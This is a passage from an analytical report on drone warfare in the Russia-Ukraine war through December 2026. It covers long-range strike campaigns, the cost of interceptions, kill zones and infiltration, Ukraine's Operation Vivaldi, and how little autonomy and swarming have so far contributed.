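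Kaushal and Cranny-Evans calculate that an average of 3.6 drone strikes followed each missile strike in a given area in 2024, and seven in 2026. They suggest that the drones return to damaged targets and prevent repairs. Another explanation they offer is that drones need time to set up at launch sites, so it is easier to send them after the missiles than alongside them. The drones also don't account for all of the improvement in Russia's air campaign, because Russia put the campaign under more unified command at about the same time and its targeting became more focused.

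In a war of attrition, an attacker can tolerate having only 10 percent of its drones arrive, because it can strike the same targets again the next week. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans doubt that the same drones would be much use to Russia at the start of a war with NATO, when it would need to knock out air bases and missile launchers quickly. Aircraft that the drones missed could take off before the next strike.

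Plichta's *Precise Mass in Action* examines Ukraine's long-range, one-way drone attacks on Russian military and industrial sites from June 2022 to January 2025. It finds that the attacks severely harmed Russia even though air defenses could shoot down the drones.

Russia's size probably helps Ukraine. In the invasion model, with five units on each side and 10 points of attack, no attackers get through. With 20 points, 2.5 units would get through, because the defenders are spread twice as thinly. The model is about armies, but a country that has to protect refineries, depots and air bases across thousands of kilometers has much the same difficulty, because the attacker chooses where to strike.

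In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with drones launched from trucks near the bases, so the drones never had to cross the defenses between Ukraine and their targets. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Even by the US estimate, the damage was large for 117 cheap drones, particularly since Russia no longer builds some of the bombers. But the raid is poor evidence that large numbers of drones overwhelm defenses, because it relied on surprise and divided the drones among several bases.

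### What an interception is worth

The cost exchange compares what an attack costs the attacker with what stopping it costs the defender. It can look hopeless for the defender. Public estimates of a Shahed's price mostly run from $20,000 to $50,000, while an interceptor for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million. (The exchange can also go the other way. In June 2019 Iran used a surface-to-air missile to bring down a US Global Hawk drone worth more than $170 million.)

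This comparison leaves out whatever the interceptor protects. Suppose an interceptor costs c and stops the drone with probability P. If nothing stops the drone, it has a chance Q of doing damage worth V. Considering that one shot alone, the defender should fire if

$$P \cdot Q \cdot V > c$$

This condition doesn't depend on the drone's price. If P is 0.8 and Q is 1, a $4 million interceptor is worth firing at any drone that would do more than $5 million of damage. A hit on a power plant could easily exceed that, even without counting deaths. A drone heading for an empty field isn't worth shooting down. Russia exploits this by sending Gerbera decoy drones alongside real weapons, since a crew that can't tell them apart may waste an interceptor on a decoy.

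The drone's price matters over a long campaign because it helps determine how many more the attacker can send. A defender could be right to fire every time and still run out of missiles. Each shot therefore carries the risk that the interceptor won't be available later to stop a ballistic missile that nothing cheaper can stop.

Scharre commented that Iran's drones in the 2026 fighting cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. The United States is far richer than Iran, though, and can afford to spend more on each interception for quite a while. It is probably limited more by how many interceptors it has and how slowly factories replace them. The price difference is a good reason to buy cheaper defenses, but whether Iran's drones overwhelmed the existing ones depends on how many got through and what they hit.

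Interceptor drones are the most promising of the cheaper defenses. Ukrainian models reportedly cost a few thousand dollars each, much less than a Shahed. In the missile model, the defender needed 750 interceptors to limit a raid of 250 drones to two expected hits. At $4 million each, those interceptors would cost $3 billion. At $3,000 each, they would cost $2.25 million, about a quarter of the price of the attacking drones at $35,000 each.

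That calculation favors the defender by assuming that interceptor drones hit as often as the missile in the example and that enough of them are within range when the raid arrives. Most interceptor drones also destroy themselves when they hit their targets, so a defender uses them up as it does missiles. They make defense much cheaper, but they are not yet the hovering swarm that Garfinkel and Dafoe had in mind, in which one drone could deal with several attackers.

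Cheap defenses are already making the attack more expensive. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that Russia's one-way drones have steadily risen in cost as it tries to get them past guns, jamming and interceptor drones. The Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, resists jamming better than the original, and the newer Geran-3 has a jet engine and can fly too high for many guns. Calcara and colleagues had argued that stealth and electronic countermeasures would similarly push the price of larger drones toward that of ordinary military aircraft. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans think Russia is now more likely to turn the Geran into a cheap cruise missile than to build more of the simple version, even if that leaves it with fewer drones.

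## What has the war in Ukraine shown about taking and holding ground?

Long-range drones can burn refineries behind the front line, but taking ground still requires soldiers to cross it. Since late 2023, neither Russia nor Ukraine has got enough soldiers across at once to break the other's defense. Russia seized about 60,000 square kilometers in the first months of its 2022 invasion. In all of 2025, its most successful year since then, it took just over 5,600, or nearly 1 percent of Ukraine, according to an AFP count reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysis shows Russia made most territorial gains in 2025* (2026).

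### Why large assaults fail

Armies traditionally break a defended line by gathering tanks, infantry and artillery at one place, surprising the defenders and pushing through before reserves arrive. Ukraine trained for this kind of attack before its failed offensive of 2023. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a RUSI study based on visits to Ukrainian units, explains why such attacks have become difficult.

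Drones and other sensors constantly monitor the ground, so defenders can see vehicles gathering before an attack. Ukrainian units routinely lay mines on the expected route while the attackers are still assembling. Defenders then use accurate weapons to hit individual vehicles at long range. If they destroy the few machines that can clear mines, the tanks behind them have no safe way forward. Attacking a weakly held spot helps less than it used to, because crews in neighboring sectors can fire into it without moving. Any attackers who get through need fuel and ammunition, and supply vehicles are often easier to hit than the soldiers at the front. This slows the advance and gives the defenders time to form a new line.

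Both armies have responded by spreading out. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank that maps the war daily, reports in *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) that neither side has been able to mass enough infantry or heavy equipment within 30 kilometers of the front to break through. It records occasional Russian attempts with whole companies or battalions, all of which failed. The Kyiv Post reports that the Institute counted four Russian mechanized or motorized assaults in one 48-hour period during Russia's spring and summer 2026 offensive, none larger than a platoon, which has only a few vehicles.

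Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model helps explain why thinly held lines have survived. In the model, the defender needed five units to hold 10 points against an attacker who must outnumber it by more than 2:1 at one of them. If drones destroy any attacking force above 0.2 units before it arrives, 0.1 units at each point is enough, and a single unit can hold the whole front. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. Drones can make up for missing infantry by limiting how much force an attacker can bring to any one place.

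Soldiers and analysts call the strip where this happens the kill zone. Watling describes a contested zone, usually 15 kilometers across, and beyond it an area up to 30 kilometers deep from which drones and artillery strike into the zone. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in May 2026 that the kill zone extended 15 to 25 kilometers from the front line and was growing. Its figure can't be compared with Watling's 15 kilometers to measure growth, because his is a total width and the institute's is a distance from the front line.

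### Many misses, many losses

Individual drones are much less reliable than their combined effect suggests. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, February 2025) attributed 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. It also found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill.

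At those rates, one hit takes between 2.5 and 5 drones on average. A unit that wants a 90 percent chance of at least one hit would need to send 5 drones at the better rate and 11 at the worse one, assuming each drone's chance of hitting is independent of the others. Since an FPV drone costs hundreds of dollars and an armored vehicle often costs millions, this is still a good exchange for the defender, even if the vehicle survives the first hit or two.

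Watling and Reynolds call their report a series of field notes rather than an academic study, and the figures are best read as estimates. Drones also film their own strikes, which makes their victims easier to count than those of artillery or mines.

### Infiltration

If drones destroy large groups of soldiers, an attacker can send very small groups instead. The Institute for the Study of War reports that infiltration has been Russia's main form of attack since 2025, usually by one to three infantrymen who use cover, poor visibility and underground passages to slip past Ukrainian positions. Watling, writing slightly earlier, describes groups of two to five. A command post follows them by drone and guides them by radio to a hiding place, where they wait for other soldiers.

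Once enough Russian soldiers have gathered, they can cut off a Ukrainian position from its supplies or attack it from behind. Their presence also forces Ukrainian crews to search the ground nearby, which exposes the crews to attack. When the weather is bad enough to hinder drones, Russia may send more soldiers through on motorcycles and buggies. The two sides' positions end up mixed together, with no continuous front line.

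Infiltration has taken towns, but very slowly. By November 26, 2025, Russian troops had been fighting inside Pokrovsk for over 118 days and had consolidated control of only 66 percent of it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025* (2025). The town, which covers about 30 square kilometers, fell after a 22-month campaign, and the Russian army did not break out beyond it.

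Small groups can enter a gap in the line, but they can't quickly exploit it. Two soldiers who have crept for days to reach a cellar need food and ammunition, and they have no vehicles to carry them deeper behind the line. Infiltration also depends on gaps, and Watling attributes many of them to Ukraine's shortage of infantry, which drones have only partly offset.

### Drones on the attack

Drones have helped attackers most by striking the roads behind the defenders. In *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*, the Institute for the Study of War describes how Russian FPV drones and loitering munitions began to hit Ukrainian supply routes systematically in the winter and spring of 2025. An elite drone unit called Rubikon developed the method while Russia was driving Ukrainian forces out of its Kursk region, and Russia then used it around Pokrovsk.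 Ukrainian soldiers there became harder to supply or relieve, and Russian infiltrators met less resistance.

Russia struggled to repeat this elsewhere. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 7, 2025* (2025) suggests that Russia may have had enough of the necessary drones and crews for only one area at a time. Ukraine was also hunting Rubikon's pilots by August 2025. Meanwhile, the unit was expanding quickly, which probably reduced the quality of its recruits and training.

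In 2026 Ukraine did something similar at greater range. It had already stepped up attacks on Russian air defenses, which let its drones fly farther behind the front. By May they were hitting trucks on roads more than 100 kilometers from the front line, and Russian sources reported strikes beyond 160 kilometers. The Institute for the Study of War located footage of at least 35 trucks and other vehicles hit in May and at least 10 trains hit in March and April. On May 21 the Russian-installed governor of Kherson region restricted civilian trucks on a main road to Crimea. This suggests the strikes were a real problem, since he had little reason to publicize one that didn't exist, but the footage doesn't show how much cargo still arrived.

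Ukraine also attacked the drones that defended Russian positions. Its drone forces reported striking 117 Russian launch positions within 24 hours in May, and they shot down more Russian drones over the battlefield with interceptors. Drone defenses depend on pilots and antennas, so an attacker who hits them can open part of the kill zone for a while.

Ukrainian armored vehicles then reappeared in attacks. In March 2026 some reached a point 19 kilometers behind previously observed Russian positions near Oleksandrivka, in southeastern Ukraine. In May others got two to five kilometers behind such positions near Borova, in the northeast. The Institute for the Study of War judges that such attacks would have been impossible in 2025 and argues that they may mark the start of a new phase of the war, with more movement and less fighting over fixed positions. It cautions that neither side could yet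 move large formations through the other's front, and that Ukraine's advantage would last only until Russia adapted.

### The front by December 2026

Events in the following months matched part of that forecast. Russia's advance had already slowed sharply, from 9.76 square kilometers a day in the first four months of 2025 to 2.9 in the same months of 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War. These figures exclude areas that Russian soldiers had only infiltrated. In April 2026 Russia lost a net 116 square kilometers.

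Ukraine began Operation Vivaldi, an offensive near the town of Lyman, in May but did not confirm it until September 15, according to NV's *'First season' of four. What to know about the Vivaldi counteroffensive* (2026). Terajima (2026) reports in *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* that Ukraine had retaken 277 square kilometers and 16 villages by October 14. It pushed one Russian army back 12 to 15 kilometers over several months, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026). In *Operation Vivaldi*, Revishvili (2026) takes the offensive as evidence that well-planned maneuver remains possible.

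The operation succeeded but was slow, averaging about two square kilometers a day. Capturing Shandryholove, a village of 0.17 square kilometers, took more than a month, according to Terajima. Ukrainian soldiers had to cross a minefield and then a river whose bridges were gone. The first group of three barely made it, and the next two groups turned back after setting off mines. Some of the infantry then crept behind the Russian defenders to cut them off, much as Russian infiltrators do.

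Elsewhere in the operation, armored vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack. The Institute's analysts read this as a sign of Ukrainian drone superiority, according to *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026). Both accounts are plausible, since a local advantage in drones does not remove mines.

Russia attempted its own breakthrough in the autumn near Dobropillia, a small town in Donetsk region, but had not achieved one by early December. In October, for the second month in a row, it lost more territory than it took, as Cole (2026) reports in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war*.

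Analysts disagree even about which side gained ground in November. The Institute for the Study of War calculated a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometers (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). The Ukrainian news report *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) instead gives a net Russian loss and puts the land Ukraine retook at 88 square kilometers. Gains are hard to measure partly because it is unclear who holds a field when soldiers from both armies are hiding in it. On either count, the change is tiny for a country of about 600,000 square kilometers.

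Ukraine had not broken through either. Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, judges that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas is very likely spent, but finds that Ukraine gained no territory in the last week of November.

Russia's losses rose while its territorial gains shrank. Ukraine's General Staff estimated that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November. That estimate may well be too high because Ukraine is a party to the war, but the trend is more informative than the exact number. Saillofest (2026), in *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an*, finds that monthly Russian losses doubled in a year, and that from January 2025 to November 2026 Russia tended to gain less ground in months when its losses were heavier. This is consistent with attacking having become harder, though it could also reflect worse-trained soldiers.

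### What autonomy has added

Most of this happened with pilots at the controls. The main battlefield use of autonomy has been terminal guidance, in which a drone steers itself over the last stretch to its target. Vehicles crossing open ground carry jammers to cut the link between drone and pilot, but a drone that is steering itself no longer needs that link. Terminal guidance would therefore help defenders stop an assault, though it would also help attackers destroy the defenders' supply trucks.

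The size of the improvement is uncertain. Developers often quote hit rates of 70 or 80 percent for guided drones. If guided drones achieved those rates in ordinary use, two would usually be enough where a unit now needs between 5 and 11. But the developers' rates are comparable with Watling and Reynolds's range only if they also count every drone launched, including those that crash or fail to find a target, and if ordinary crews fly the drones. Watling and Reynolds's range comes from frontline units and covers FPV drones in general, so it isn't a controlled test of guidance software.

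Russian military bloggers complain that jamming doesn't stop the Hornet, an American-made one-way attack drone with a range of about 150 kilometers. They credit its success against supply roads to AI and its Starlink satellite connection. They have no commercial reason to praise the drone, so their complaint deserves some weight. But they are in a poor position to know why the drone gets through, and the satellite link, rather than AI, might explain much of its resistance to jamming. For short flights, both armies already use a simpler solution, FPV drones that trail a thin optical fiber. The fiber carries the pilot's signals without radio and requires no autonomy.

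Coordinated swarms have played only a small part. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian soldiers had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 combat missions, typically with three drones. The soldiers set the target area, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes with one another. In February 2026 a Russian blogger claimed that Ukraine had put 300 to 400 drones over one small sector at the same time. Even if the number is right, it shows only that Ukraine used many drones at once, not that they operated as the intelligent swarms Scharre forecast.

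Confirming that a drone has chosen its own target is harder still, because video of a strike looks the same whether a person or software made the choice. A drone that locks on to a vehicle its pilot selected is not an autonomous weapon. The bloggers who feared in May 2026 that the Hornet might become fully automatic within six to 12 months evidently did not think it already was.

In August 2025 Ukraine made all its units use Delta, software that combines drone video and other sensor data into one shared map. The Institute for the Study of War thinks this improved Ukrainian planning, and it may have contributed more to the gains of 2026 than any autonomy in the drones.

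### Are drones really the cause?

The front in Ukraine has been largely static since late 2023. Ukraine enormously expanded its drone production and use only in 2024, after mines and prepared defenses had stopped its 2023 offensive. Drones therefore can't be the original cause of the stalemate, though they may have made it harder to break.

Mines and artillery remain part of the defense, and both work better with drones overhead. A minefield slows a column, drones find the column, and artillery or more drones destroy it. The commander whose battalion took Shandryholove said the Russians had mined the area unusually heavily because they "couldn't stop us any other way". His account suggests that mines can still make an advance very slow even where the attacker has suppressed the defender's drones.

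Manpower explains some of the change from year to year. Russia's losses have reportedly exceeded its recruitment since December 2025, and in early 2026 it recruited an average of 940 contract soldiers a day, short of the roughly 1,100 it needed to meet its annual target. Watling also criticizes Russia for sending infantry forward with little training or support, which wastes many of the opportunities its drones and artillery create. A better army might have advanced faster against the same defenses.

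Ukraine's gains in 2026 may likewise owe much to a temporary lead. A Ukrainian official said in April that Ukraine had 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one. On February 1 SpaceX cut Russian forces off from Starlink, which disrupted their communications and forced drone crews to use antennas that were easier to spot. The Institute for the Study of War judges that the cutoff helped Ukraine but was not the main cause of its gains, because Ukraine had begun its counterattacks by January 29.

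The best evidence about the offense-defense balance comes from comparing 2025 with 2026. Russia attacked supply roads more effectively in 2025 and gained ground, then Ukraine did so in 2026 and regained some of it. Neither side's temporary lead produced a breakthrough. This suggests that drones have made ground easier to hold, adding to the effect of mines and artillery, while still letting whichever side is ahead advance slowly.

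### Would other armies face the same front?

Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles* reports a warning from Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, that Western armies should not depend on drones as Ukraine does, given the problems Ukraine is having with them. Ukraine turned to drones partly because it lacked shells and soldiers, and Russia has since had years of practice in countering them. Bronk argues that NATO would do better to build on its advantage in the air. Its aircraft could destroy Russian air defenses and then bomb the artillery, headquarters and supply depots behind the front, which neither side in Ukraine can do freely. On this view, the war is stalemated in good part because neither side has air superiority.

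Watling also doubts that NATO troops preparing to retake lost territory should adopt the methods of Ukrainian units assigned to wear down an invader. But the obstacles he identifies would arise elsewhere too, because any competent opponent could use cheap drones to watch a column assemble, hit its engineering vehicles and attack its supplies.

Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, argues that the change is more lasting and that uncrewed systems have opened "a new chapter" in warfare. Her evidence includes interviews from 2024 to 2026 with Ukrainian soldiers, outside experts and people in the defense industry. The interviewees know this war well, but their experience can't show whether an army with air superiority would face the same difficulty.

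Control of the air would probably weaken the kill zone without removing it. Aircraft can bomb drone factories, depots and the roads to the front, but they are poorly suited to finding thousands of drone pilots in cellars or chasing small, low-flying drones. Drones may also make air superiority easier to win. By January 2026 the open-source project Oryx had visually confirmed the destruction of 77 Russian surface-to-air missile systems and 23 radar stations during the previous year, and Ukraine had used mainly drones for such attacks. In May 2026 Ukraine's defense minister announced that the first domestically made glide bomb was ready for combat. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the damage to Russian air defenses may let Ukrainian aircraft fly close enough to the front to use the bomb against targets in the Russian rear.
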